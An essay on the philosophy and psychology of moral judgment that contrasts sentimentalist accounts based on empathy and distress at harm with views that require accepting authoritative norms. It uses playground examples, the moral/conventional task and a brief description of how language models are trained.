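# Whether moral judgment requires accepting authoritative norms or can rest on sensitivity to harm and empathy

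## What is being asked when we ask whether someone makes a moral judgment?

A moral judgment is a kind of verdict on an action, a person or a practice, for example that stealing is wrong, that a friend behaved badly or that slavery was evil. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about what somebody needs in order to make one. Sentimentalists, whose tradition goes back to Shaftesbury, Hutcheson and Hume in the eighteenth century, hold that moral judgments consist of, or at least rest on, emotions or dispositions to feel them. On a simple version of this view, the emotions needed are distress at another's pain and empathy with the sufferer. More demanding views also require the judge to take some norm to be binding and accept that it ought to guide what people do. Who counts as a moral judge depends on which view is right, and the doubtful cases include infants, other animals, psychopathic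 offenders and, more recently, language models.

The word "moral" has two senses that are easily confused. The American philosopher William Frankena noted in *Ethics* (1973) that it sometimes means "right" or "good", the opposite of "immoral", and sometimes means "pertaining to morality", the opposite of "nonmoral". Someone who sincerely believes that a man must kill to restore his family's honour has probably made a moral judgment in the second sense, even though the judgment is terrible. In Frankena's example from American football, a person who says that the right thing to do on fourth down with thirteen yards to go is to punt may be correct but has not made a moral judgment.

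The question here is only whether a judgment is moral rather than nonmoral. Specialists also lose track of this distinction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, some psychologists offer evidence that a judgment is moral rather than conventional, then write as though they had shown it to be true. Frankena's *O definiowaniu sądów, zasad i kodeksów moralnych* (1973), an article published in Polish, separates three problems: how moral judgments differ from other judgments about what to do or value, what words like "good" and "right" mean in their moral use, and how anyone could justify a moral judgment. A person can answer the first without being able to answer the third.

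In *Ethics*, Frankena compared morality with prudence, law and convention. In prudence, what a person should do depends on what she wants or what serves her interest, whereas what is morally right does not depend wholly on either. A legislature or court can deliberately change the law, and the state backs it with force, whereas nobody can repeal a moral rule by decree, and its sanctions are mostly praise and blame. Convention resembles morality in both these respects, but it deals with less important matters and rests largely on appearance, taste and convenience. These differences between social institutions leave open what must be going on in a particular person for her "that's wrong" to be a moral judgment rather than a prudential, legal or conventional one.

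### The swing and the pajamas

The developmental psychologist Elliot Turiel described a nursery-school child who wants a swing that another child is using, so pushes him off and hits him. A four-year-old who sees this, and also sees a child come to school in pajamas, may say "You're not supposed to do that" both times. Has she made the same kind of judgment each time?

Turiel's teacher Lawrence Kohlberg thought that children of this age have only one notion of wrongness, roughly that of behaviour that gets punished. Turiel doubted it, and he needed a way to find out which kind of judgment a child was making without asking her to define "moral". The interview that he and his collaborators built is now known as the moral/conventional task. Kelly, Stich and colleagues (2007), in *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction*, set out its questions one by one:

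- Was the act wrong, and if so, how serious was it?
- Does its wrongness depend on a rule or on someone in charge? Suppose the teacher said that this school has no rule against pushing. Would it be right to push then?
- Does the rule hold for everyone everywhere, or only for some people in some circumstances? The interviewer may ask about a school in another country, or about the same act long ago.
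- Why is it wrong?

Questions for small children have to be worded very plainly. Larry Nucci, one of Turiel's collaborators, includes an interview with a four-year-old in *Social Domain Theory*, on his website MoralEdK12. The interviewer asks her whether she saw something that just happened at her preschool, whether it is something you are supposed to do, whether there is a rule about it, and whether it would be all right if there were no rule. Sackris reports in *Dissolving the Moral-Conventional Distinction* that Turiel asked a similar question about pajamas, whether it would be okay to wear them to school if there were no rule against it.

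Researchers then sort the answers. On this scheme, a child treats the act as a moral transgression if she says it is wrong and would stay wrong with the teacher's permission and in other places and times. She treats it as a conventional transgression if she calls it wrong but says it would be acceptable with permission, and also in other places and times. Researchers count reasons about harm, injustice and the violation of rights as moral, and reasons about custom, good order, adult authority and the threat of punishment as conventional. The scheme has no category for mixed answers, such as when a child says that pushing stays wrong if the teacher allows it but would be fine in another country.

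### Harm, feeling and norms

Many different things could lie behind the onlooker's verdict on the swing, and everyday language has too few words for them.

Harm-sensitivity is a disposition to detect suffering or damage to others and to respond against it. A child who winces when the boy lands shows it, and so does one who shouts "Stop!" or helps him up. Harm-sensitivity need not involve feeling. A lifeguard near the end of a long shift may spot a struggling swimmer and pull him out with little or no emotion.

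Empathy is narrower. It means sharing another person's feeling because that person has it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy* distinguishes it from several reactions that often accompany it. Imagine five children watching the boy cry. The first starts to cry too, without realizing that his crying caused hers, much as newborns do when they hear each other. This is emotional contagion. The second feels his hurt and knows that it is his, and only she empathizes in the strict sense. The third feels sorry for him and wants his pain to stop. This is concern for his welfare, which philosophers also call sympathy. The fourth is merely upset by the noise and wants to get away from it, which is personal distress. The fifth works out from his tears and scraped knee that he is in pain, but feels nothing. Some psychologists call this "cognitive empathy", a label that can mislead because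 it covers anyone who knows what another person feels, however they know it.

Concern for someone does not require sharing their feeling, since recognizing that they are in need may be enough. Shared feeling can also fail to produce concern, as when a person finds another's pain so overwhelming that she attends only to her own upset. Some writers use "empathy" more broadly than others. The psychologist Martin Hoffman counted as empathy the sadness of an adult who watches a child play happily, unaware of having been diagnosed with a serious illness. If empathy means sharing another's feeling, the adult feels concern rather than empathy, because the child is not sad. So the claim that moral judgment needs empathy can be plausible or hopeless, depending on which reaction the speaker means.

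The demanding views instead use the concept of a norm, which is a standard for how to behave in some type of situation. *What Roles Do Emotions Play in Morality?* (Kauppinen, 2022) describes social norms as standards that a group shares and enforces with sanctions, and contrasts them with orders. "Don't eat the rabbit I killed!" is a command from a stronger individual, and fear is reason enough to obey it. "Don't eat animals killed by others!" is a general demand made in the name of the group, and people can obey it because they regard it as authoritative.

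Norm-authority is the binding force that people take a moral norm to have, regardless of what anyone wants or permits. Recipes lack this force. The rule for making a Martini, an example in *Preschoolers but not adults treat instrumental norms as imperatives*, applies only to people who want to make one. The rule against pushing still applies to a child who badly wants the swing.

Cognitive endorsement means accepting a norm as one that ought to guide conduct, not merely being moved to act in line with it. If a stern upbringing makes a child flinch whenever she raises her hand to somebody, her behaviour fits the norm against hitting, but she may never have accepted that norm. Accounts differ on how much acceptance requires. Frankena described people who "internalize" their society's rules, taking them as their own and regulating themselves by them. He allowed that this process may be quite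 irrational, and that people think the rules through and become able to criticize them only later, if ever. Kauppinen likewise gives a modest requirement for moral agency, that a person be sensitive to supposed moral norms or reasons as such, but adds that many philosophers also require the ability to step back from one's other motives and reflect on what one ought to do. A four-year-old might meet the modest requirement and fail the stricter one, so anyone who makes endorsement a condition of moral judgment needs to specify what it involves.

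Norm-authority is easily confused with authority independence. Norm-authority is the binding force of a norm. Authority independence, which the teacher question tests, means that a child's verdict stays the same even if an authority such as the teacher permits the act. Somebody who takes the norm against pushing to bind everyone, whatever anyone permits, should certainly keep her verdict when the teacher gives permission. But a child can also keep her verdict without accepting a binding norm. A child asked whether it would be all right to touch a hot stove if the teacher said so will presumably say no, because it would still burn her, and that answer requires only a dislike of being burned. Similarly, a child might say that pushing stays wrong because the boy would still get hurt, and have in mind only the hurt and her aversion to it. Much of the dispute between sentimentalists and their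 critics is about whether anything more lies behind her answer, and an answer to the teacher question alone cannot settle it.

### Three claims about emotion

Nearly everyone accepts that emotions influence what people regard as right and wrong. The disagreement is about what kind of role emotions play, and it covers three claims that writers do not always distinguish.

The causal claim is that emotions produce moral judgments or influence them. The developmental claim is that nobody could acquire the capacity for moral judgment without emotions. The constitutive claim is that an emotion, or a disposition to feel one, is part of what a moral judgment is, so a verdict without either would be some other kind of judgment.

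Emotion Researcher's *Four Unwarranted Assumptions about the Role of Emotion in Moral Judgment* cites an experiment in which people felt disgust under hypnotic suggestion while they read certain stories, and came to think that characters who were doing nothing objectionable were "up to no good". Taken at face value, this is evidence for the causal claim that emotions influence moral judgments, but it gives little support to the constitutive claim that emotions are part of them. A headache can lower the marks a teacher gives without being part of what a mark is. Evidence that emotions merely accompany moral judgments is weaker still, because the emotion may come after the judgment and only motivate the person to act on it. Pölzler's *Moral Judgements and Emotions* accordingly separates the question of whether emotions occur together with moral judgments from the questions of whether they influence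 them, suffice for them or are necessary for them.

The developmental claim is similarly independent. Someone who goes blind at thirty still knows what "red" means, even if she needed her eyes to learn it. Likewise, someone who learned as a child that pushing is wrong, through years of wincing when other children fell, might still judge it wrong after an injury left her unable to feel that distress. Her case would be a problem for a constitutive claim that requires a present feeling or a working disposition to feel, but the developmental claim allows for it.

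Jesse Prinz and Hanno Sauer have argued that the evidence shows emotions to be both necessary and sufficient for moral judgment, and that this is best explained by emotions constituting moral judgments. Eggers (2022), in *Are emotions necessary and sufficient for moral judgement*, denies that the evidence shows either, and adds that their conclusion would not follow even if it did. This last point seems logically right. In a room full of gas, a spark may be necessary and sufficient for an explosion, but it is a cause of the explosion, not part of it.

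*Internalism and modal strength*, a commentary on Prinz's work, records the objection that dispassionate moral judgment could still be possible even if every ordinary moral judgment rests on emotion. Prinz can answer that he is offering an explanation, which does not have to follow deductively. In the commentary, he replies that every study finds emotions when people judge morally, that judgments subside when the emotions go, and that the constitutive view explains this whole pattern better than its rivals do. If the pattern were that complete, the constitutive view would be a reasonable bet, but a few clear cases of judgment without feeling would make it much less likely.

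Claims about empathy also need separate treatment. *From ape empathy to human morality?* recounts that Prinz asked whether empathy is necessary for moral judgment, moral development or moral motivation. He answered no to all three, but left room for other emotions. So refuting the view that moral judgment needs empathy would not refute Prinz's sentimentalism.

### The search for a definition

It would help to have an agreed definition of moral judgment against which to check the onlooker at the swing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Morality* (2002), such a definition identifies what moral theories are theories of, and it lets psychologists design experiments without prejudging too much about what a moral code must contain. Philosophers worked hard at this for several decades after R. M. Hare published *The Language of Morals* in 1952. Among the conditions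 that they proposed were these:

- Moral rules are universalizable, which for Hare meant that they contain no names or definite descriptions. "Nobody may push Tom" fails, and "nobody may push a smaller child" passes.
- Moral rules are prescriptive (also Hare's idea): they entail imperatives. Whoever accepts that pushing is wrong has committed herself to "don't push".
- Moral principles are overriding. A person's principle is a moral one only if she ranks it above her other principles when they conflict.
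- Social sanctions follow when someone breaks a moral rule, from the reproach of neighbours to ostracism. Some philosophers added the guilt or shame with which offenders punish themselves.
- Moral rules have a certain content. Stephen Toulmin built in a concern for the harmony of society, and Kurt Baier required that the rules be for the good of everyone alike.

None of these conditions won general agreement. Alasdair MacIntyre argued that many moral judgments are neither universalizable nor prescriptive in Hare's sense. Followers of Wittgenstein denied that there are any necessary conditions, because they thought the things people call moral have only a family resemblance. Counterexamples are also easy to construct. Someone may say that it is wrong to ignore a beggar but admit that her own comfort matters more to her. If moral principles override all others by definition, she has not made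 a moral judgment, which is hard to believe.

The philosophers also disagreed about their aim. Hare, H. L. A. Hart and Alan Gewirth wanted to describe how people use the concept of morality. Frankena wanted to say how people should use it, and he counted Richard Brandt and G. H. von Wright as allies. The aim affects which objections count against a proposal. If it is to describe usage, the woman who ignores the beggar is a serious problem for overridingness, because ordinary speakers would call her judgment a moral one. A reformer can reply that ordinary speakers should draw the line elsewhere, but he must then give a reason, which will depend on what he wants the concept for.

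Turiel based his interview on this unfinished debate. The questions about other places and times come from universalizability. The teacher question comes from Gewirth's idea that moral obligations set requirements which people cannot rightly evade by appealing to their desires, their opinions or the practices of their institutions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the moral/conventional distinction objects that Turiel neither resolved the disputes about these features nor argued that people ought to adopt them as the test of the moral. He adopted them as a hypothesis. A child's answers therefore show directly whether her verdict has these features, but they show that it is a moral judgment only if the hypothesis is correct.

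Sackris goes further and doubts that moral judgment is a distinct kind of judgment. On his view there are only normative judgments, some of which people treat as weightier than others, and no special mental process marks off the moral ones. If he is right, the search for a definition failed because there was no distinct kind to define. We could still ask whether the onlooker responds to the boy's pain and whether she takes a norm to bind the child who pushed him, since these are facts about her even if "moral" turns out to be a loose label.

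### How language models are trained

A language model can also produce verdicts on the swing and the pajamas. The model is a large network of adjustable numbers, typically trained in two phases. In the first, developers run an enormous quantity of text through it. At each point the network assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers to make the piece that actually came next more probable. After trillions of such steps, the model can continue a story about a playground quarrel much as a human writer might. In the second phase, people typically write sample replies for the model to imitate, and raters compare pairs of replies it has generated. A second model learns to predict the raters' preferences, and an algorithm uses those predictions as a numerical reward, adjusting the first model towards replies that score higher. Developers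 may also use ratings from other models that apply written principles, or automatic checks where an answer is plainly right or wrong, as in arithmetic. When a model writes that pushing the boy was wrong and would have been wrong even with the teacher's permission, the sentence may therefore owe something both to the many people who wrote similar things and to the raters who preferred such replies.

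## How could moral judgment be built from empathy and distress at harm?

A girl sees a boy pushed to the ground, and his crying upsets her. Sentimentalists have to explain how she gets from being upset to judging that pushing him was wrong. They disagree about what causes the relevant feeling, what the feeling is, and at what point the idea of wrongness comes in. David Hume and Adam Smith gave detailed explanations in the eighteenth century, which many later writers have adapted or disputed.

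### Hume and Smith on sympathy

Shaftesbury and Hutcheson had held that people have a moral sense, an inborn tendency to like some motives and actions and dislike others. Hume and Smith wanted to explain this tendency instead of taking it as basic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Sentimentalism* (2014), both relied on what they called "sympathy", which was closer to empathy than to concern.

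For Hume, sympathy works by association. In a passage quoted in Prinz's *Against Empathy* (2011), he describes how his mind passes from the effects of a passion, such as someone's voice and gestures, to the passion itself, and forms so lively an idea of it that he comes to feel it too. The association also runs from causes to effects, so the girl can feel something of the boy's pain when she sees him fall, before he makes a sound. She then connects the pain with the character of the child who caused it. Hume thought that we feel a special pleasure in thinking about character traits that reliably please people, and a special displeasure at traits that reliably hurt them. She therefore first condemns a trait, such as cruelty, of which the push is a sign.

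Hume saw that uncorrected sympathy would lead to strange verdicts. We sympathize most with people who are close to us or resemble us, yet we can admire a stranger or even an enemy. Sympathy also depends on results, yet we do not think worse of an honest and generous woman because she is in prison and cannot help anyone. Hume's solution was that people correct their first reactions. If everyone called "vicious" whatever displeased them at the time, they would constantly contradict one another, and a person who uses such a word expects the audience to agree. So speakers take up a "common point of view", setting aside their own interests and moods and considering how someone's character affects the people around him. The pushed boy's sister and the pusher's sister could agree from this point of view, whatever they felt at first. Hume also allowed that feelings sometimes do not change, and that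 people then correct only their language. This is quite a concession for a sentimentalist, because it means someone can give a verdict without the matching feeling.

Smith gave imagination a larger role. In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), the onlooker imagines herself in the boy's place and compares what she would feel there with what he seems to feel. If the two roughly match, she notices this with pleasure, and that pleasure is her approval of his reaction. Smith thought we evaluate beliefs, jokes and business decisions in the same way, so a match of feelings is not enough to make a judgment moral. For blame, he added resentment. The onlooker thinks the push deserves blame if she can sympathize with the boy's resentment but not with the motives of the child who pushed him. Her resentment must also be one that an impartial spectator, someone with no stake in the quarrel, would share.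 Smith also used this spectator to explain conscience. Because we want others to sympathize with us, we learn to see our own conduct as the spectator would.

### Blair's violence inhibition mechanism

In the 1990s the psychologist James Blair proposed a much simpler explanation. Ethologists had suggested that many social animals have a built-in brake on aggression, so that a dog, for example, may stop attacking when its opponent bares its throat. Blair argued that humans have something similar, called the violence inhibition mechanism. Metapsychology's *The Psychopath*, a review of a later book on his theory, describes the mechanism as innate and shared by many mammals. A sad face or the sound of sobbing triggers it, and the aggressor stops and withdraws.

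Learning then extends the mechanism from tears to the acts that cause them. A toddler pushes another child, the other child cries, and the toddler finds the crying unpleasant. After enough of these episodes, the thought of pushing becomes unpleasant even when nobody is crying. Nobody cries when a child wears pajamas to school, so children never develop the same aversion to that. This would explain why children answer the teacher question differently in the two cases. A teacher can cancel the rule about pajamas, but her permission does not remove the aversion to pushing.

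On this theory, another person's display of distress causes aversion, and we judge a kind of act wrong once that aversion has become attached to it. The toddler does not need empathy in the strict sense, because her aversion may not resemble what the other child feels, and she does not have to know whose feeling it is. Blair inferred that people in whom this mechanism fails should have trouble telling moral rules from conventional ones, and he tested this on psychopathic offenders.

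Prinz (2007), in *Is Morality Innate*, doubts that any such mechanism exists. He says Blair's main evidence is that pictures of people in pain distress us, and we might react this way only because another person's scream is a sign of danger, like the sight of a snake or a bear. He also argues that we don't need a special mechanism to explain why children hold back in play fights, since friends don't want to injure each other. These are good objections to the biology, but Blair could give up the comparison with dogs and still say that children learn an aversion to acts that make others cry.

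Miller, Hannikainen and Cushman (2014), in *Bad Actions or Bad Outcomes*, distinguish "outcome aversion", which includes empathy with the victim, from "action aversion", a dislike of performing the act itself, and they developed a scale to measure each. Miller and Cushman (2013) present evidence that action aversion can depend on superficial features, such as how an act looks or what movement it takes. If so, it is a poor guide to what people think is wrong. For example, an actor may hate stabbing a colleague with a rubber knife on stage without believing that it is wrong.

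### A fall and a push

Suppose nobody pushes the boy, but he loses his grip on the swing, lands just as hard and cries just as loudly. If the onlooker is responding to his distress, she should feel the same as before. She may think both times that something bad has happened, but she will think that somebody did something wrong only when another child pushed him.

The philosopher Shaun Nichols uses cases like this to object to Blair. As Sinclair explains in a review of Nichols's 2004 book *Sentimental Rules*, people do not treat every harmful event that upsets them as a transgression. Distress might explain why the onlooker thinks the event is bad, but not why she thinks the push is wrong. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt traces most moral judgments to quick flashes of liking and disliking, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly objects that we do not regard everything we dislike,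 or even everything that angers us, as morally wrong.

Blair can reply that, on his theory, the aversion attaches to acts, and falling off a swing is not something one child does to another. But some accidents are acts. A girl who runs past without looking and knocks the boy down moves in much the same way as one who pushes him, and he cries just as much. Adults also judge such accidents differently from deliberate harm. When they read about a woman who gives her friend poison, believing it is sugar, they mostly consider her act permissible, although the friend dies.

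Perhaps Blair only needs to add a detector of intentions to his mechanism, so that the onlooker notices whether someone caused the distress on purpose. Levy suggests something similar in another review of *Sentimental Rules*. He thinks "wrong" may combine "bad" with "blameworthy", and that we can blame only agents who can control what they do in light of what they know to be good. It is bad if a cat kills a mouse slowly, but the cat has done no wrong.

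Another case involving two children raises a problem for this repair. Both want the last free swing, they agree to toss a coin, and the loser bursts into tears. The winner foresaw this, took the swing deliberately, and could have stopped the tears by giving it up. Most people would still say that she did nothing wrong. Conversely, a pickpocket does wrong even if his victim never notices and goes home happy. A theory of "wrong" therefore needs to separate the forbidden ways of upsetting people from the permitted ones, and to cover forbidden acts that upset nobody.

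Hume and Smith do better here than Blair. For Hume, a push may reveal a cruel character, whereas a fall reveals nothing about anyone's character. But clumsiness is also a lasting trait that reliably hurts people, and we do not usually think a clumsy child wicked. Smith's appeal to resentment is more promising, and Kauppinen (2013) develops it in *Empathy, Emotion Regulation, and Moral Judgment*. He distinguishes sharing someone's pain from sharing their "reactive attitudes", P. F. Strawson's name for feelings such as resentment and gratitude. We feel these in response to the good will, ill will or indifference that others show us, not merely to the harm they cause. The boy who slipped is in pain but has nobody to resent, so the onlooker has no resentment to share.

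Empathizing with different people can lead us to conflicting resentments. In Kauppinen's example, a beggar politely asks a rich man for a coin, and the rich man brushes past him. If we empathize with the beggar, we resent the rich man. If we empathize with the rich man, who says that he worked hard for his money, we may even resent the beggar. Siding with whichever man we know better would ease our discomfort but prolong the quarrel. Kauppinen thinks that we therefore regulate our empathy, empathizing less with people close to us and more with distant people, until we reach a response that anyone who did the same could share. With practice this can become automatic. He also allows us to correct a victim's mistakes about the facts when we imagine the victim's situation, so we can resent the pickpocket even though his victim is happy.

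Prinz objects that anger at a wrongdoer is already disapproval. If the onlooker catches her anger from the boy who was pushed, then he disapproved first, and empathy only passed his disapproval on. This seems right, but the boy's own disapproval still has to be explained. The loser of the coin toss may resent the winner as strongly as the boy resents the child who pushed him. Smith and Kauppinen can say that an impartial spectator would not share the loser's resentment. But if the spectator doesn't share it because the winner of a fair toss is entitled to the swing, the spectator is relying on a rule. Kauppinen could answer that people learn not to resent fair tosses because such resentment would bring back the quarrels that tosses settle. That might explain how a community's feelings converge without presupposing a rule, though it explains less about what a four-year-old has in mind.

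### Slote on warmth and coldness

Michael Slote's *Moral Sentimentalism* (2010) starts from the agent's motives instead of the victim's suffering. Someone who helps a hurt child out of empathic concern feels warmly towards the child. An observer who empathizes with the helper picks up this warmth, and Slote holds that the second-hand warmth is moral approval. Actions that show no such concern seem cold to the observer, and the chill she feels in response is disapproval.

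This lets Slote distinguish accidents from a push without a rule. Nobody was cold towards the boy who slipped, and the girl who ran into him may be horrified at what she did.

The difficulty for Slote is that the warmth or coldness of a motive does not determine whether an action is right or wrong. Watson, in *Comments on Michael Slote's moral sentimentalism*, argues that we sometimes empathize with an agent and still judge her action wrong. A father who lies in court to save his guilty son is a likely example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds opposite cases, such as when we approve of a person who does the right thing from a bare sense of duty, although we find no warmth to share. If the winner of the coin toss climbs onto the swing without glancing at the weeping loser, we may find her cold and still think she was entitled to her turn.

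Prinz also objects that a failure to empathize does not amount to blame, since we fail to empathize with people whose tastes we do not share, yet do not hold their tastes against them. Slote says that approval and disapproval "enter into the making of moral judgments", which might allow a judgment to contain more than warmth or chill. But then the extra ingredient could be what distinguishes "wrong" from "cold", and Slote would need to explain it.

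### Prinz on anger and guilt

In *Is Morality Innate*, Prinz grounds moral norms in emotions of praise and blame, without appealing to empathy. To have a moral attitude towards some kind of act, a person must be disposed to feel an emotion such as guilt or shame if she does it herself, and one such as anger, contempt or disgust if someone else does. Prinz calls this disposition a sentiment. Because it persists when she isn't feeling the emotions, she can disapprove of theft even while asleep, much as she can be fond of her brother.

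Prinz's test case is a friend accidentally cutting her finger open. You might feel disgusted, but you would not feel guilty or ashamed if you cut your own finger, so your disgust is not a moral attitude. The same goes for the fall from the swing. Prinz adds that moral emotions must extend to quarrels we are not involved in, and that mature judges also react to other people's emotions, as when we are angry at an offender for feeling no remorse. He takes these conditions together to be sufficient for a moral attitude, but insists only that the combination of self-blame and other-blame is necessary.

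In *Against Empathy*, Prinz explains how a child could acquire such dispositions without feeling anything for the victim. Adults shout at her, send her to her room or take away a treat. She becomes frightened, sad or ashamed, and worries about losing their love. She also imitates their outrage when other children misbehave. Once the punishment starts, she may no longer think about the victim. Later, classifying an act as stealing is enough to make her angry, even if she doesn't think about anybody's suffering. Prinz can therefore easily explain why people condemn tax evasion, whose victims are hard to picture.

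Prinz argues that these emotions constitute a moral judgment, instead of accompanying one, because a person can satisfy any other analysis without making a moral judgment. Somebody may be convinced that an act would maximize happiness and still not believe that it is good. But if she is enraged when others do something and would feel guilty if she did it, he thinks she does believe that it is wrong. She can still ask whether it really is wrong, but not whether she is making a moral judgment.

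That last step is open to doubt. A woman whose parents taught her that dancing is sinful might have long since decided that it is harmless, yet still feel guilty when she dances and irritated when she sees others do it. Prinz seems committed to saying that she judges dancing to be wrong. He could say that she has conflicting views, and people in her position do sometimes talk like that. Jones (2006) holds in *Metaethics and emotions research* that genuine moral judgments must respond to reasons, so Jones would say that the woman's feelings are not enough. On this view, the subjects of the hypnosis experiments have moral concepts only if they would withdraw their verdicts on learning that induced disgust fully explained those verdicts. The woman has already withdrawn her verdict on dancing, though she still has the feelings.

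Whether Prinz's account does without rules depends on what we count as a rule. A disposition to blame anybody, including oneself, for a certain kind of act is general and applies to new cases, so it works much like a rule. Prinz himself speaks of "sentimental norms". His account needs adults who scold the child for grabbing the swing but not for winning it in a toss. She learns the distinction from them, and her anger then preserves it without a separate list of prohibitions in her head.

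### Nichols on rules backed by feeling

In *Norms with feeling* (2002), Nichols argues that the ability to tell moral from conventional violations depends on both an affective mechanism, such as a disposition to be upset by others' suffering, and a separate "normative theory", a body of information about which actions are prohibited. A small child's normative theory may be as simple as "no hitting".

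This account gives the right result in each playground case. When the boy slips, the onlooker is upset but knows of no rule that anyone has broken, so she thinks the event bad but not wrong. Wearing pajamas to school breaks a rule that has no strong feeling behind it, so she treats the offence as conventional. The push breaks a rule against a kind of act that would upset her even without the rule, so she calls it wrong even if the teacher permits it. The coin toss leaves a child in tears, but no rule forbids winning, so she does not judge it wrong. Nichols also predicted that people would treat other emotionally charged rules as more than conventional, and he reported that they do so with rules against disgusting behaviour.

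According to 2012 UMass Boston course notes on Nichols's book, he holds that small children can feel concern before they can make moral judgments. On his theory, they still lack the rules that moral judgment also requires.

An adult does not have to feel anything each time she applies such a rule. Smith observed that we make most of our moral judgments by general rules, which we draw from our emotional responses to particular cases. Nichols's theory is therefore much weaker than Prinz's claim that emotions constitute moral judgments, but Sinclair complains that it is hard to say exactly how weak. Nichols says that moral judgment "depends" on rules and affect, but denies that the two together are sufficient or that the judge must have the feeling at the time. He seems to require that she had a suitable feeling towards acts of that kind at some point. Sinclair replies that many people think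 tax avoidance wrong without being disgusted by it. The theory is easier to defend if Nichols restricts it to judgments about harmful acts like hitting, which he calls core moral judgment.

There is some experimental evidence that rules influence moral judgment separately from emotion. Most people think it permissible to divert a train so that it kills one person instead of five, but not to push a stranger in front of a train to save five. Some psychologists attribute the difference to the emotional force of pushing. In *Moral dilemmas and moral rules*, Nichols and Mallon (2006) gave people versions of these dilemmas with much of the emotion removed, and found a similar difference in two experiments. In a third, people distinguished breaking a moral rule from acting wrongly all things considered. So rules seem to affect verdicts even when feelings are weak, although a rule alone does not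 settle the verdict.

If rules and feelings are separate, their frequent agreement needs explaining. In *Sentimentalism naturalized*, Nichols explains it partly by history, arguing that rules that fit people's emotions are more likely to survive from one generation to the next. Levy objects that even a slight advantage should have spread such rules quickly to almost every society, yet by Nichols's own account some of them became widely accepted only recently. Levy prefers the explanation that our emotions evolved because they support norms that helped our ancestors.

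Lawrence Blum raises a different worry in *Empathy and Moral Psychology* (2011). He thinks Nichols's view of concern is too thin, because Nichols treats concern as a brief inner state and loses sight of the difference between caring about someone who suffers and other reactions to suffering. The difference matters because, if the onlooker only dislikes the noise of crying, her rule against pushing rests on the same sort of feeling as a rule against scraping chalk on a blackboard.

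### Having a rule without endorsing it

Sentimentalists therefore disagree about norms as well as emotions. Blair and Slote try to derive wrongness from feeling alone, Prinz builds norms out of feelings, and Nichols adds norms learned separately. None of them requires the person judging to think about why a norm should bind anyone, which leaves open how she must relate to it.

Knowing about a rule is not enough for moral judgment, even in someone who is upset to see it broken. A lodger may know that his landlady forbids anyone to swat flies, and he may hate seeing it done, but he considers the rule silly and his own reaction squeamish, so he does not think that swatting flies is wrong. Nichols can accept this, since he does not claim that the knowledge and the feeling are sufficient. He also assumes that people have a general capacity to be guided by rules, and the lodger does not let his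 landlady's rule guide him when he is alone.

A four-year-old who has absorbed the rule "no pushing" is in a different position from the lodger. She follows the rule most of the time, and she gets upset and protests when others break it. She may never have asked whether the rule has authority over her or ought to guide anyone's conduct. Nichols holds that she can still make a core moral judgment.

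## What more do the demanding views require?

Several philosophers would say that this four-year-old has not yet made a moral judgment, or that we need to know more about her before we can tell. Some ask whether she thinks of the rule as binding, others whether she has made it her own, or whether she could question it. Immanuel Kant wanted to know what gives an action moral worth, and Christine Korsgaard wanted to know why moral claims have any authority over us, so turning their views into conditions on somebody who says "that's wrong" takes some interpretation.

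### Kant and Hare on universal laws

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant describes people who help others simply because they enjoy making them happy. He thinks they deserve praise and encouragement, but that their actions have no moral worth, because an inclination leads somebody to do her duty only by luck. The onlooker's sympathy is unreliable in this way. It might move her to help the boy on the ground, but it might also move her to take the swing from the winner of a fair coin toss because the loser is crying.

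Kant thinks that a person should act out of respect for a moral law. This law commands every rational being, whatever they want, so a person can test a policy by asking whether she could will that everyone adopt it. A child who means to push others off any swing she wants could not will this, because others would then push her off too. The law must also come from the person's own reason. A child who obeys it only because the teacher would be angry is acting from prudence. So to judge an act wrong, in Kant's view, a person must think that it breaks a law that binds everyone, and must recognise that law as one she gives herself. Kant admits that respect is a feeling, but he thinks that, unlike fear or liking, it is produced by reason.

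Hare kept the universality but left each person to decide which principles to accept. *Freedom and Reason* (1963) gives an example with three men, whom we can call Adam, Ben and Carl. Adam owes Ben money, Ben owes Carl money, and the law allows creditors to send debtors to prison. Ben is inclined to say that he ought to send Adam to prison. If he means this as a moral judgment, he commits himself to a principle that also tells Carl to send Ben to prison. Hare thinks moral judgments are prescriptive, so accepting that principle requires Ben to be willing for Carl to imprison him. If he is not, he has to stop saying that he ought to imprison Adam, though he can still want to.

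Hare's judge must therefore be ready to prescribe the same thing in every similar case, including those in which she would be the one to suffer. She has to imagine being in the other person's position, but she does not need to be fond of anybody. Hare accepted that a Nazi so fanatical that he would want to be killed himself if he turned out to be Jewish passes this test, and that his judgment is a moral one, though appalling. By contrast, someone who calls an act "wrong" only to report what other people call wrong does not prescribe anything. Hare described this as using the word in inverted commas.

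### Korsgaard and Joyce on reasons and authority

Korsgaard starts from the fact that people are aware of their own impulses. Suppose the onlooker feels a strong urge to hit the child who pushed the boy. According to *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), once she notices the urge, she has to decide whether it gives her a reason to act. Her answer depends on how she thinks of herself, perhaps as a friend or a sister, and ultimately as a human being. If she cannot approve of acting on the urge under any such description, it gives her no reason to act. Likewise, her distress at the boy's crying inclines her to do something, but she thinks she ought to do it only if she endorses the inclination.

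Korsgaard thinks a moral judge must be able to step back from her reactions and accept or reject them as reasons. Korsgaard calls this reflective endorsement, and she doubts that other animals can do it.

In *The Evolution of Morality* (2006), the philosopher Richard Joyce sets a different condition. To make a moral judgment, a person must think of a demand as inescapable, meaning that it applies to people whatever their aims, and as authoritative, meaning that they have a real reason to comply. She could do this without examining her own motives.

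*A Gibbardian Account of (Narrow) Moral Concepts* (Darwall, 2022) discusses an example from Philippa Foot which shows that a demand can be inescapable without being authoritative. Etiquette requires guests to answer in the third person when an invitation is written in the third person. The rule applies even to a guest who doesn't care about etiquette, yet he may have no reason to follow it. Joyce would say that a child who thought of the ban on pushing in this way was not thinking of it as a moral demand.

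Joyce has a similar complaint about theories on which "wrong" means roughly "such that an ideal observer would disapprove". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he points out that a person might, without being irrational, be as unmoved by the thought of such disapproval as by the thought that drunken Vikings would mock what she did. Joyce doubts that any demand has the authority that people attribute to moral demands. He still thinks that people make moral judgments constantly, though they may be mistaken every time.

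### Gibbard and Darwall on guilt and blame

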